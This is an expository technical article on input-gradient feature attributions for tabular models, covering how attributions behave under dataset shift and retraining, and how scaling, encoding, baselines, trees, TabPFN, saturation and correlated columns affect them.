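# Input-gradient attributions for tabular models and their stability across environments

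## Input gradients, tabular models and environments

Tabular data are arranged in rows and named columns, where each column has its own meaning, unit and type. For example, a bank's file of loan applicants has one row per applicant and columns for income, debt and age. A model of such data takes the values in one row as its features and returns a number, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. An attribution gives each feature a score for how much a prediction depends on it. The input gradient is a simple attribution, defined as the vector of partial derivatives of one model output with respect to the input features at a given row.

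Banks, hospitals and scientists often use a model on data that differ from its training data. They apply it in another region or retrain it a year later on newer records. The attributions may change when this happens, and attributions that stay the same may still be wrong.

### From coefficients to gradients

In linear regression the model is f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. Increasing xₖ by one unit, with the other features fixed, changes the prediction by βₖ, which is also the partial derivative of f with respect to xₖ. Since the slope of a linear model is the same everywhere, one vector of coefficients describes the features' effects on the prediction for every row.

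A neural network has no single coefficient vector. It may have thousands of weights for a dozen columns, and no one weight corresponds to income or debt. But its function f still has partial derivatives wherever it is smooth, and for a small change δ to a row x₀ they give the approximation f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·δ. The gradient ∇f(x₀) is thus the coefficient vector of the linear model tangent to f at x₀, and it has to be computed separately for each row.

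Take an invented loan model in which the score is 0.01 × income − 0.0002 × debt², with both columns in thousands of dollars, and suppose that the bank lends at a score of 0.5. The gradient is 0.01 for income and −0.0004 × debt for debt. Applicant A earns 40 and owes 10, and so has a score of 0.38. Applicant B earns 90 and owes 50, and has a score of 0.40. The bank refuses both, but their gradients differ: (0.01, −0.004) for A and (0.01, −0.02) for B. Income is the stronger lever for A and debt is the stronger lever for B. (The comparison makes sense only because both columns share a unit; income in single dollars would have an entry a thousand times smaller.)

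The same example shows that a gradient is reliable only near the input where it is computed. Based on B's gradient, paying off 5 thousand dollars would close the gap of 0.10, but the true score at a debt of 45 is 0.495, just short of the threshold. Averaging the two gradients would not help either, since the mean entry for debt, −0.012, describes neither applicant.

### Where the idea came from

Some of the earliest demonstrations of input-gradient attributions used tabular data. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the "explanation vector" of a two-class model as the gradient of the predicted probability p(x) at the row being explained. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and the entry's absolute value gives the strength of the effect. For classifiers that return only a label,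 they fitted a smooth substitute to those labels and differentiated it.

Their main experiment used 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. Each row of the data held one compound's counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a model with smooth predicted probabilities, on 2,000 compounds and computed the gradient at each of the other 4,512. Then they ranked the substructures by mean gradient and compared the ranking with chemical knowledge that the model had not been given. Of ten substructures already known to cause mutations, nine ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19; the tenth, which occurred in very few compounds, ranked 81st. Five substructures known to counteract mutation had a mean rank of 138.

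Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, and their gradients were positive in almost all the compounds that contained them. In steroids, however, their gradients were just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect, so the model had probably learned a real exception. If the test file had contained only steroids, the same model's average gradient for epoxides would have been near zero, and an analyst with only that file would have concluded that epoxides hardly matter.

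Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to image classifiers and noted the earlier work. They too started from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows the importance of a pixel, and replaced the weights with the derivative of the class score at the given image. They displayed only the magnitudes, as an image called a saliency map. For a loan applicant, dropping the sign would lose essential information, because the sign shows whether to raise or lower a feature.

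Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, proposed using the gradient to interpret any regression or classification model, either row by row or averaged over the test set. He wrote that he could find no earlier use of partial derivatives for interpretation, though Baehrens and colleagues had published theirs seven years before. His examples used film reviews. In one, the network's input was a row of zeros and ones marking which words appeared in a review, and a linear classifier built from the average gradient gave the same prediction as the network on 24,907 of 25,000 test reviews. The average gradient summarised this network very well because the network had learned a nearly linear function, but it would not summarise the loan model above well.

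Both papers on general models discuss the assumption of a stable population. Hechtlinger justified evaluating the gradient on test rows by the usual assumption that training and test rows come from the same population, and advised checking this in each case. Baehrens and colleagues warned that a gradient explains the model, which may not capture the true situation, and that when a model wrongly assumes a stable population, the explanation has the same fault.

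### Environments and shifts

An environment is a setting, such as a region, hospital or year, with its own joint distribution of features and outcome. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes environments as different conditions under which the same variables are measured, including different places, times and experimental setups. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner et al., 2023) assembles 15 prediction tasks from public tables, whose environments include geographic regions, schools and hospital patients' insurance types. In-distribution data come from the environments used in training, and out-of-distribution data come from an environment left out of training.

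The joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y factors in two equivalent ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) and P(X, Y) = P(X | Y) P(Y) (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023). The common types of dataset shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the distribution of the features | P(Y \| X) | A bank opens in a student town: applicants earn less, but those with equal income and debt repay as often as before. |
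| Concept shift | P(Y \| X), the distribution of the outcome given the features | Nothing in particular | In a recession, applicants with the same income and debt default more often. |
| Label shift | P(Y), the frequency of the classes | P(X \| Y) | In a bad winter more patients have influenza, but those who have it show the usual symptoms. |

Covariate shift arises when the selection of rows depends only on their features. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose model for tables, simulates it by giving each row a weight that falls with its distance from a randomly drawn point in feature space. Because the weights are computed without the outcome, P(Y | X) does not change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes covariate shift as the natural assumption when the features cause the outcome.

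Label shift can change P(Y | X) as well as P(Y), so it is less distinct from other kinds of shift than the table suggests. Suppose that 80% of influenza patients and 20% of other patients have a fever. If influenza rises from 10% to 20% of all patients, the probability of influenza given a fever rises from about 31% to 50%, by Bayes' rule. Label shift is distinguished only by the fact that P(X | Y), the distribution of features within each class, stays the same.

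Real tables seldom show one type alone. Gardner and colleagues hold that nearly all shifts in practice are an unknown mixture of the three. The damage also varies a good deal. Their tuned tree-based baselines lost 34.5 percentage points of accuracy between schools, on the task of predicting whether a pupil answers the next question correctly, but only 1.3 points between regions on a task of predicting income. (They kept only tasks with a statistically significant loss or gain, so the collection says little about how often shifts do harm.)

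It is less clear which type of shift dominates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common. One likely reason is that tables omit relevant variables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) refers to missing variables whose distribution differs between the old and new settings. For example, if rents differ between two cities and the table has no column for rent, the same income will predict repayment differently. Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, found that in-distribution accuracy and the change in class frequencies together account for 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. The two findings are compatible because Gardner and colleagues, as they acknowledge, use "label shift" for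 any change in P(Y), and a recession that changes P(Y | X) will usually change the share of defaults too.

### Pooled training and invariant predictors

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way to train on data from several environments, pools all the training rows and minimises the average loss, ignoring which environment each row came from. An invariant predictor instead uses features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment.

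In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, restated here in medical terms, X₁ is a risk factor, Y is the severity of a disease and X₂ is a blood marker that the disease raises. Severity is the risk factor plus noise, and the marker is severity plus noise of variance 1. The risk factor and the noise in severity each have variance σ², which is 10 in one hospital and 20 in another. Least-squares regression on both features gives coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) for the risk factor and σ²/(σ² + 1) for the marker. These are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first hospital, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regression on the risk factor alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both hospitals.

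ERM on equal numbers of rows from each hospital yields coefficients of about 0.06 and 0.94, which are also the model's input gradient. They describe the model exactly but are badly misleading about the disease, since treating the marker would do nothing for the patient. The invariant predictor has the gradient (1, 0), which matches the causal structure, but it is less accurate in the first hospital, where its mean squared error is 10, against 0.91 for the regression on both features. A hospital that never expects its data to change might reasonably prefer a model that uses the marker.

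Writers on causality have discussed the link between invariance and causes since at least the 1940s. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this link into a statistical method for finding the causes of an outcome. They use the fact that the distribution of an outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same under interventions on any variables except the outcome itself. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the best prediction from the features be the same across environments, even if the scatter around it differs. Features that look invariant need not be causes, however. If the environments are identical, every set of features looks invariant, and with environments as similar as the two hospitals, a small sample might not reveal the difference between 0.91 and 0.95. Training methods aimed at invariance also don't always achieve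 it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives cases where the method of Arjovsky and colleagues finds a predictor that does worse than ERM in new environments.

### Three questions about stability

Writers on explanation use "stable" and "robust" to mean several different things, an inconsistency that Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) note in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*. At least three questions need to be kept separate.

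One kind of stability is whether the attribution stays the same after a small change to the row. Much of this work is adversarial, with researchers looking for small input changes that disrupt the explanation but leave the prediction unchanged. The model and the environment stay fixed.

Another question is whether the attributions of one trained model differ between environments, which calls for a fixed-model comparison. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) made one in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* They trained a model of urban growth on eight of nine world regions and then examined its explanations in the ninth. Because the model is fixed, its gradient at any particular row cannot change. But the analyst evaluates the gradient at different rows in the new environment, and the relation it expresses may no longer hold there.

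In a retrained-model comparison, an analyst trains one model on data from before a shift and another on data from after it, then compares the two functions' attributions on the same rows. Meyer and colleagues study this case, starting the second model from the weights of the first.

A linear model shows that the answers can differ. Its gradient is the same at every row, so the model would pass both tests perfectly, since neither a small change to a row nor a move to a new region can alter the gradient. Retraining can still change it, as the coefficients in the two hospitals show. The discussion below covers the fixed-model and retrained-model comparisons.

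Retraining matters most directly to people who act on an explanation. Meyer and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal and so tries to earn more. Meanwhile, the lender retrains the model, and credit history becomes the deciding feature. The explanation was accurate when the applicant received it, but the effort may be wasted. Using an unchanged model in a new region creates a different problem, because the advice will correctly describe the score, but the score may no longer predict who repays.

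Scientists can also use the gradient to infer a relation in the world, such as how population relates to the spread of cities. For this use, an attribution must be both faithful and plausible, two standards that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how well the attribution matches what the model does when features are changed, and plausibility is how well it matches what domain experts believe. If the gradient for population differs between Africa and Europe, cities may grow differently in the two regions, or the model may have learned something peculiar to its training regions. Agreement between regions would not settle the matter either. In the hospital example, the marker's coefficient changes only from 0.91 to 0.95, but this stability does not indicate that the marker is a cause.

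## Computing input gradients on tabular data

Computing an input gradient takes a single pass through a network, but the analyst must first choose which output to differentiate and what unit to use for each column, and then how to summarise the gradients across rows. Two analysts who choose differently can report different attributions for the same model. A reader comparing environments could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the shift between them.

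### From a row to a reported score

A two-class model usually computes a raw score z, called the logit, and converts it into a probability p with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The analyst can differentiate either one. By the chain rule, ∂p/∂xⱼ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xⱼ. Within one row, the two gradients rank the features identically, because the factor p(1 − p) multiplies every entry. Comparisons between rows can differ greatly, because the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Suppose a model's logit has the same slope everywhere, and a bank moves the model from a region of borderline applicants to one of very safe applicants. The average logit gradient stays the same, while the average probability gradient falls by a factor of about 25. Both results are correct, because they measure the sensitivity of different outputs.

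With more than two classes, the ranking of features can depend on whether one differentiates a logit or a probability. The softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities, gives ∂p_c/∂xⱼ = p_c(∂z_c/∂xⱼ − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ). Adding the same function of x to every logit can change the logit gradients without changing any probability, so two networks could make identical predictions and have different logit gradients. The gradients of probabilities and of differences between logits stay the same.

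In classification, the gradient also depends on which class's score is differentiated. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses the class the model predicts for each row. In a loan model, income would then tend to have a positive entry for accepted applicants and a negative one for refused applicants, and these would partly cancel in a signed average. Using one class, such as repayment, for all rows is safer. In regression, the output is the prediction itself, although its unit may need converting. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) standardises the outcome before training, so its gradients are in standard deviations of the outcome.

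Next, the analyst holds the weights fixed and differentiates the model's output with respect to the row, whereas training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. For example, an invented network has inputs u (standardised income) and v (standardised debt), hidden units h₁ = max(0, u − v) and h₂ = max(0, v), and logit z = 2h₁ − h₂. At u = 1 and v = 0.5, both hidden units are active, so ∂z/∂u = 2 and ∂z/∂v = −2 − 1 = −3. The predicted probability is p = σ(0.5) = 0.62. Multiplying the logit gradients by p(1 − p) = 0.235 gives probability gradients of 0.47 for income and −0.71 for debt.

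At u = 0.4 and v = 0.5, however, h₁ is inactive and the derivative for income is zero, even though increasing u to 0.6 would activate h₁ and raise the logit by 0.2. Networks built from such units are piecewise linear, so their gradients are constant within each linear region of feature space and jump at its edges.

Software computes all the entries of the input gradient in one backward pass. For a model without accessible derivatives, Hechtlinger suggests the finite difference [f(x with xₖ + h) − f(x)]/h for a small step h. This requires one extra prediction per column, so a table with 100 columns needs 101 predictions per row.

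The last choice is how to report the results. A signed average shows the typical direction of an effect, but it can hide a strong one. If a feature has a gradient of 0.3 in half the rows and −0.3 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average magnitude is 0.3. Katakam divides each magnitude by the sum of all magnitudes in the row, which makes methods with different scales comparable but discards the sign and the overall steepness. For example, the gradients (0.2, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.2) both become (0.67, 0.33). A feature's share can also change when its gradient doesn't. If (0.2, −0.1) changes to (0.2, −0.2), the first feature's share falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

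A fuller summary is the average gradient outer product, M = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient at row i. Its diagonal holds each feature's mean squared gradient, and its off-diagonal entries show which pairs of features tend to have large gradients in the same rows and whether their signs agree.

### Units and scaling

Because the size of a derivative depends on the column's unit, analysts usually standardise each column by subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation s. If u = (x − m)/s, then the gradient per standard deviation is ∂f/∂u = s · ∂f/∂x.

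Expressing gradients per standard deviation makes the attribution depend on the spread of the data. Suppose a model's derivative for income is 0.02 per thousand dollars in every row. In a region where income has a standard deviation of 10 thousand dollars, the gradient per standard deviation is 0.2. In a second region, where the standard deviation is 30 thousand, it is 0.6. Suppose also that the derivative for debt is −0.03 per thousand dollars and that debt has a standard deviation of 10 thousand in both regions, which gives a gradient of −0.3 per standard deviation. Ranked by absolute value, debt comes first in the first region and income comes first in the second, although the model is the same in both.

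In this case the analyst refits the scaler only to report the result. Refitting the scaler that feeds the model would change the function itself, because that scaler is part of it. The gradient would still be 0.2 per standard deviation, but a standard deviation would now be $30,000, so the slope would drop to about 0.007 per $1,000. An applicant who earns $30,000 more than the regional mean would gain 0.2 instead of 0.6, even though the standardised gradient had not changed.

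Murphy and Shrestha standardise all features with training-set statistics, which keeps the function the same for new rows. A comparison between environments can also use these statistics and report each environment's standard deviations separately. A gradient per local standard deviation is also valid. It measures roughly how much the output changes with a typical difference between local applicants, so it depends on the applicants as well as the model.

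Other transformations also change what the gradient means. If the model receives the logarithm of income x, the derivative with respect to that column is x · ∂f/∂x, which measures the effect of a proportional change in income. When income is 50 thousand and ∂f/∂x is 0.02 per thousand, this derivative is 1, so a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01 to the output.

### Categorical columns and missing values

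Suppose a column z equals 1 for home owners and 0 for everyone else, and the model returns sigmoid(3z). The derivative is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 at z = 0 and about 0.14 at z = 1, so a non-owner gets an attribution of 0.75 and an owner gets 0.14. Neither is close to the actual change in output from z = 0 to z = 1, which is 0.953 − 0.5 = 0.453. The derivative describes the effect of a very small change in z, which never occurs in the table, and the curve flattens between 0 and 1.

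The error also depends on the environment. The average derivative is 0.69 if 10% of applicants own a home and 0.20 if 90% do, but the finite difference f(z = 1) − f(z = 0) is 0.453 at both rates. Hechtlinger's film-review model had one binary column per word. He differentiated as if each column could move slightly beyond 0 and 1, and proposed the same for categorical data in general. This was harmless in his case because the model was nearly linear, so the derivative and the difference were almost equal.

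When a category with several levels is encoded as one column per level, the individual gradient entries depend partly on how the model behaves at impossible rows. Suppose three columns mark whether an applicant rents, owns or has a mortgage, so exactly one of them equals 1 in each real row. Adding c × (the sum of the three columns − 1) to the model changes no prediction on any real row, but it adds c to each of the three gradient entries. The difference between two entries doesn't depend on c, and it approximates the effect of switching from one category to the other. The finite difference gives that effect exactly, but the switch can still create an unrealistic applicant, such as a home owner with a positive monthly rent.

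Some models replace categories with arbitrary integers. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that version 2 of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, first encodes categories as numbers and normalises every feature. If a region is coded as 3, the derivative measures the effect of a small change in that code, such as to 3.01, which matches no region. Numbering the regions in another order would also change the derivative.

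Other networks map each category to an embedding, a vector of numbers adjusted during training. In another of his film-review models, Hechtlinger differentiated the output with respect to a word's 50-number vector and used the length of that gradient as the word's score. The length has no sign and is hard to compare between models. If one network's vectors are twice as long as another's and the weights that follow them are half as large, the predictions are identical, but the first network's gradients are half as long. For a switch from category a to category b with vectors e_a and e_b, the product ∇ₑf · (e_b − e_a) avoids both problems, though it is only a linear approximation of the change in output.

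Missing values need similar care. If a table marks an unknown income with −999, the derivative there describes the effect of a small change in that code, such as from −999 to −998.9, and multiplying even a derivative of 0.001 by −999 gives a score of about −1. The column's mean is a less extreme replacement, but the gradient then describes an applicant with average income. If a second column marks the value as missing, the two columns have to change together. A finite difference can change both at once, unlike a single partial derivative.

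Dropping incomplete rows avoids missing values but narrows the population. Katakam did this with the Adult income data, reducing it from 48,842 rows to 45,222. If people in one region leave a question blank more often than people in another, the remaining rows may differ between regions for that reason alone.

### Variants of the gradient

Several methods modify the plain gradient. In the table below, x is the row to explain, and all derivatives are of the same output f.

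| Method | Score of feature j | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ(x) | A meaningful zero for each column |
| Integrated Gradients | (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα | A baseline row x′ and a number of steps |
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I) | A noise level σ and a number of draws n |
| Expected Gradients | The mean of Integrated Gradients over baselines x′ drawn from data | Background data |

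Gradient times input is in units of the output, so switching from dollars to thousands of dollars doesn't change it, but moving the zero point does. If an applicant earns 40 thousand dollars, the mean is 50 thousand and the derivative is 0.02 per thousand dollars, the score is 0.8 on the raw column and −0.2 on the standardised one. The standard deviation cancels out of the product but the mean doesn't, so refitting the scaler's mean in a new region can reverse the sign.

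Integrated Gradients uses an explicit reference point, the baseline x′. It averages the gradient along a straight line from x′ to the row x, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between x and x′ in that feature. The resulting scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The earlier loan model outputs 0.01 × income − 0.0002 × debt². If the baseline is the mean, (65, 30), of applicants A (income 40, debt 10) and B (income 90, debt 50), B's score for income is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. The gradient for debt averages −0.016 along the line, so B's score for debt is 20 × −0.016 = −0.32. The two scores sum to −0.07, which equals B's output of 0.40 minus the baseline's 0.47.

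Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Katakam uses 50 steps and evaluates each at its end, which in this example would give −0.3216 for debt instead of −0.32. Katakam also keeps the same class as the output along the whole line, because completeness would fail if the class changed partway.

The baseline is a larger source of disagreement. If the analyst uses applicant A as the baseline, B's scores become 0.50 for income and −0.48 for debt, so income ranks first. Both Katakam and Murphy and Shrestha use the training mean. Using each environment's own mean instead would change the attributions for the same row, even if the model stayed the same.

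Expected Gradients averages scores over many baselines instead of using one. With A and B as the background data, B's score for debt is the average of −0.48 (from A) and 0 (from B itself), which is −0.24. Integrated Gradients from the mean of A and B gave −0.32. The two differ because debt enters the model as a square, and the average of the squared debts isn't the square of the average debt. The scores add up to B's output minus the mean output over the background data, so they depend on the choice of background rows, just as Integrated Gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline.

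SmoothGrad has no baseline. It averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the row, which is equivalent to differentiating a blurred version of the model. In the small network, the gradient for income was zero at u = 0.4 and v = 0.5. With a noise level of 0.1, about 24% of the noisy copies have u > v, where the slope is 2, so SmoothGrad gives 0.48. With a noise level of 0.5, it gives 0.89. Averaging reduces the influence of kinks in the function, which is also why SmoothGrad comes up in studies of retraining. A single noise level only makes sense for standardised columns, but 0.1 standard deviations is $1,000 in one of the two regions above and $3,000 in the other. Noise also turns a 0/1 column into values such as 0.3 or 1.2.

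Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient before multiplying it by the distance from the baseline. The filter is the matrix M, computed on training rows and restricted to eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest. It strengthens directions in which the training gradients are consistently large and removes weak ones as noise. The drawback is that a row's attribution also depends on gradients at other rows, so recomputing M in a new environment changes the attribution there.

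Straight lines between rows are questionable for tables because, as Murphy and Shrestha point out, columns have different scales and meanings, and a line from the baseline may pass through implausible rows. They demonstrated a related problem on functions of two features by moving a small bump around the origin while computing attributions at one fixed point. The Integrated Gradients attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point, although the bump was always far from the point itself.

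Reveal-IG, an alternative to Integrated Gradients, starts from the training values of each column, gradually shifts weight to those near the row's own value, and attributes the resulting change in the mean prediction. It differentiates with respect to these weights, so the model itself doesn't have to be differentiable. On a table of bicycle rentals, it takes about 1.5 seconds per row, compared with a few milliseconds for Integrated Gradients. Because it combines the columns independently, it can still create unrealistic rows.

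### Decision trees and forests

The plain gradient gives no useful attributions for tree models, which are very common in tabular work. A regression tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts a constant in each, so its derivative is zero inside every box and undefined at the edges. Random forests and boosted trees add up such functions, so their gradients are also zero almost everywhere, however strongly the predictions depend on the features.

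Finite differences don't help much, because the estimated slope depends almost entirely on the step size. Suppose a tree predicts 0.3 for incomes up to 50 thousand and 0.6 above that. At an income of 49.9 thousand, a step of 0.01 gives a slope of 0, a step of 0.2 gives 1.5, and a step of 10 gives 0.03.

*Regression Trees Know Calculus* (Wycoff, 2024) estimates slopes using a step size taken from the tree itself. At a node that covers the range from l to u along the column it splits, the estimated slope is 2(μ_R − μ_L)/(u − l), where μ_L and μ_R are the mean outcomes to the left and right of the split. If the node covers incomes from 20 to 80 thousand dollars and the two means are 0.3 and 0.6, the slope is 2 × 0.3/60 = 0.01 per thousand dollars. The factor of 2 appears because the centres of the two sides are half the node's width apart, wherever the split falls. The formula assumes that the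 rows are spread evenly across the range. If they cluster at the ends, the estimated slope is too steep, so a tree trained on a different mix of rows can give different estimates even when the underlying relation is the same.

Each node yields only one partial derivative, so Wycoff's algorithm assembles the whole gradient down the tree, starting with a vector of zeros at the top. Each node copies its parent's vector and overwrites the entry for the column it splits. A row receives the vector of the deepest split on its path, with zeros for columns the path never splits. For a forest, one can average the estimates over the trees. Integrated Gradients can also be applied to trees by averaging the estimated gradient at random points along the line from the baseline to the row.

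Wycoff proves that the estimate converges to the gradient of the function that generated the data, provided that this function is smooth, the features are continuous and the splits alternate between columns. More splits make the nodes narrower, which reduces the error from curvature, but the means become noisier because each node has fewer rows. Ordinary trees instead choose the split that reduces the error most. On a linear function, with all columns scaled to the same range, a column with eight times the slope of another gets about three splits before the other gets any. A shallow tree would therefore assign the column with the smaller slope a gradient of zero.

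Wycoff's practical evidence is mostly indirect. On eight regression tables, he computed the average outer product of the estimated gradients and added its leading directions to the data as new columns. The error of a depth-8 tree fell from 0.862 to 0.586 on the kin40k dataset, but only from 0.405 to 0.402 on bicycle rentals. The results were considerably weaker when he converted the tasks to classification by predicting whether each outcome was above the median. Many real tables have both categorical inputs and missing data, which he leaves to future work.

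The estimate approximates the slope of the relation in the data, smoothed over the width of a node, rather than the derivative of the tree, which is zero. How faithful it is to the tree depends on the size of the change in the input. It may describe the tree's response to an extra 20 thousand dollars reasonably well but fail to describe its response to an extra 100 dollars.

### In-context models such as TabPFN

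TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a new table's labelled training rows, called the context, and the rows to predict, it returns predictions without changing its weights. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) describes the result as an ordinary function of the test row, f_{D,θ}, where D is the training data and θ the weights. An input gradient of TabPFN therefore measures how the prediction changes with the row being explained, while the context and weights stay fixed.

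Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, call computing input gradients straightforward and include it in their software package. In the version of TabPFN they studied, training rows attend to each other, while test rows attend only to training rows. Changing one test row therefore doesn't affect the prediction for another, so an analyst can sum the outputs for a batch of test rows and differentiate the sum once to get each row's gradient.

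Rundel and colleagues also hold the test rows fixed and take the gradient of the average test loss with respect to one training row's features and label. The length of this gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to that row, so it scores a row of the context rather than a column.

The standard TabPFN package now also supports input gradients. Release notes in NewReleases' *github PriorLabs/TabPFN v8.2.0* list an example script that extracts the gradients of predictions with respect to the input data on a breast-cancer table. Preprocessing complicates their use, however. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, advises users in its *Changelog* (2026) to pass in raw tables because the software handles text categories and missing values automatically. A text entry has no derivative, so a gradient can exist only for the numbers that replace it. If the software normalises a column, the analyst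 also has to know whether the derivative refers to the column before or after normalisation.

Prior Labs says TabPFN's smooth predictions make explanations more stable, but McCarter's plots of the first version suggest some caution. With one training row at −1 and another of the opposite class at +1, the predicted probability had a small wiggle between them instead of rising steadily, and the gradient can have the wrong sign there. The wiggle mostly disappeared when he averaged predictions over several passes with the features and class labels in different orders. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, an analyst should differentiate the averaged prediction that people use.

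Gradients keep TabPFN's context fixed, while several other explanations of the model change it. Rundel and colleagues compute Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over many subsets of features, by deleting columns from both the context and the test rows. *Explaining TabPFN*, a guide to the shapiq software library for computing such values, uses the same strategy. Each deletion produces a new function, as if the model had been retrained without that column. If a table holds income in both dollars and euros, deleting either column may barely change the predictions, because the other carries the same information, but the gradient can still be large for both.

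The classification of a comparison between environments also depends on both the weights θ and the context D. If a hospital replaces last year's patients with this year's as the context, the function changes even though θ doesn't, so comparing the two years is a retrained-model comparison. A fixed-model comparison would keep last year's patients as the context and vary only the rows to explain.

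## Whether input gradients show what a tabular model relies on

Comparing attributions between environments assumes that each attribution describes the model. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) calls input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model", because they are its first-order linear approximation. This is true by definition for a small enough change to a row. But people usually read an attribution to answer a larger question, such as why a bank refused an applicant or whether the model uses age at all, and the derivative may not answer it.

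*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that different measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features. In a table, removing a value often means replacing it with the column's mean. In the earlier loan model, the derivative for income is 0.01 for every applicant, but replacing an applicant's income with the mean doesn't change the score if the income already equals the mean. Both results are correct, since a raise would still increase this applicant's score.

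### Saturation

A feature saturates when the output no longer responds to small changes in it. Suppose a lender scores couples by min(1, total income/50), with incomes in thousands of dollars. A network can represent this with a single hidden unit, as 1 − max(0, 1 − total/50). If each partner earns 50, the score is 1 and its derivative with respect to each income is zero. Replacing either income with zero also leaves the score at 1, because the other income is enough. The score falls to 0 only when both incomes are replaced with zero.

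The zero gradient correctly describes the effect of a raise, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores income, since income is the only input it uses.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) deals with saturation by computing gradients at a series of inputs scaled up from a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does. With a baseline of zero income for both partners, the slope for each income is 1/50 over the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and zero over the second half. Each income's attribution is therefore 50 × 0.5 × 1/50 = 0.5, and together they account for the whole score. But if each partner earns 30 in the baseline, the function is flat along the entire line and both attributions are zero again.

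The sigmoid function causes saturation too, because its slope is close to zero at probabilities near 0 or 1. Differentiating the logit avoids this, but not saturation from a flat region inside the network, as in the couple's case. Saturated probabilities are common in practice. In Katakam's synthetic tests, the networks gave their predicted class an average probability of 0.98 to 0.99, and about 0.94 even on the rows they misclassified.

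### Columns that vary together

When two columns always change together, the data do not determine how the model should divide its weight between them. Suppose a table has two standardised income columns, one from the application form and one from tax records, that agree in every training row. If the outcome equals income, any linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 predicts perfectly.

The starting weights determine which of these models training produces. Because the columns are identical, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Starting weights of (0.5, −0.3) end at (0.9, 0.1), while starting weights of (1.0, −0.4) end at (1.2, −0.2). The second model has a negative gradient for tax-record income, although the outcome rises with it.

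Both gradients are faithful. If a clerk typed too high a value in the tax record alone, the first model's prediction would rise and the second model's would fall. But neither gradient entry shows how the prediction depends on income. To find that, an analyst needs the derivative along the direction in which both columns rise together, which is w₁ + w₂ = 1 in both models.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a related result for neural networks. Theorem 4.1 covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on rows of d columns that all lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ. At a point in the subspace, the gradient can have a large component orthogonal to it, where the data never vary. The lower bound on the size of this component grows with ℓ/d, the share of directions missing from the data, and with the share of hidden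 units that are active. As in the linear example, training adds only combinations of the training rows to the first-layer weights, so the weights keep their initial components in the missing directions.

Columns that together encode one categorical variable sum to a constant, so they meet the theorem's condition after centring. Most other columns are only approximately dependent, so the data determine the gradient only weakly in the rare directions, and a few unusual rows can have a large influence on it. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, reduces the leftover component.

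Correlated columns can mislead in another way even when the gradient is fully determined. Suppose a clinic records patients' clothed weight in one column and the weight of their clothes in another. A disease depends on body weight, and clothing weight is unrelated to both body weight and the disease. The best linear model subtracts the second column from the first, so its gradient has entries of equal size and opposite sign. Clothing weight is a suppressor variable, which means it has no association with the outcome but helps the model remove noise from another column.

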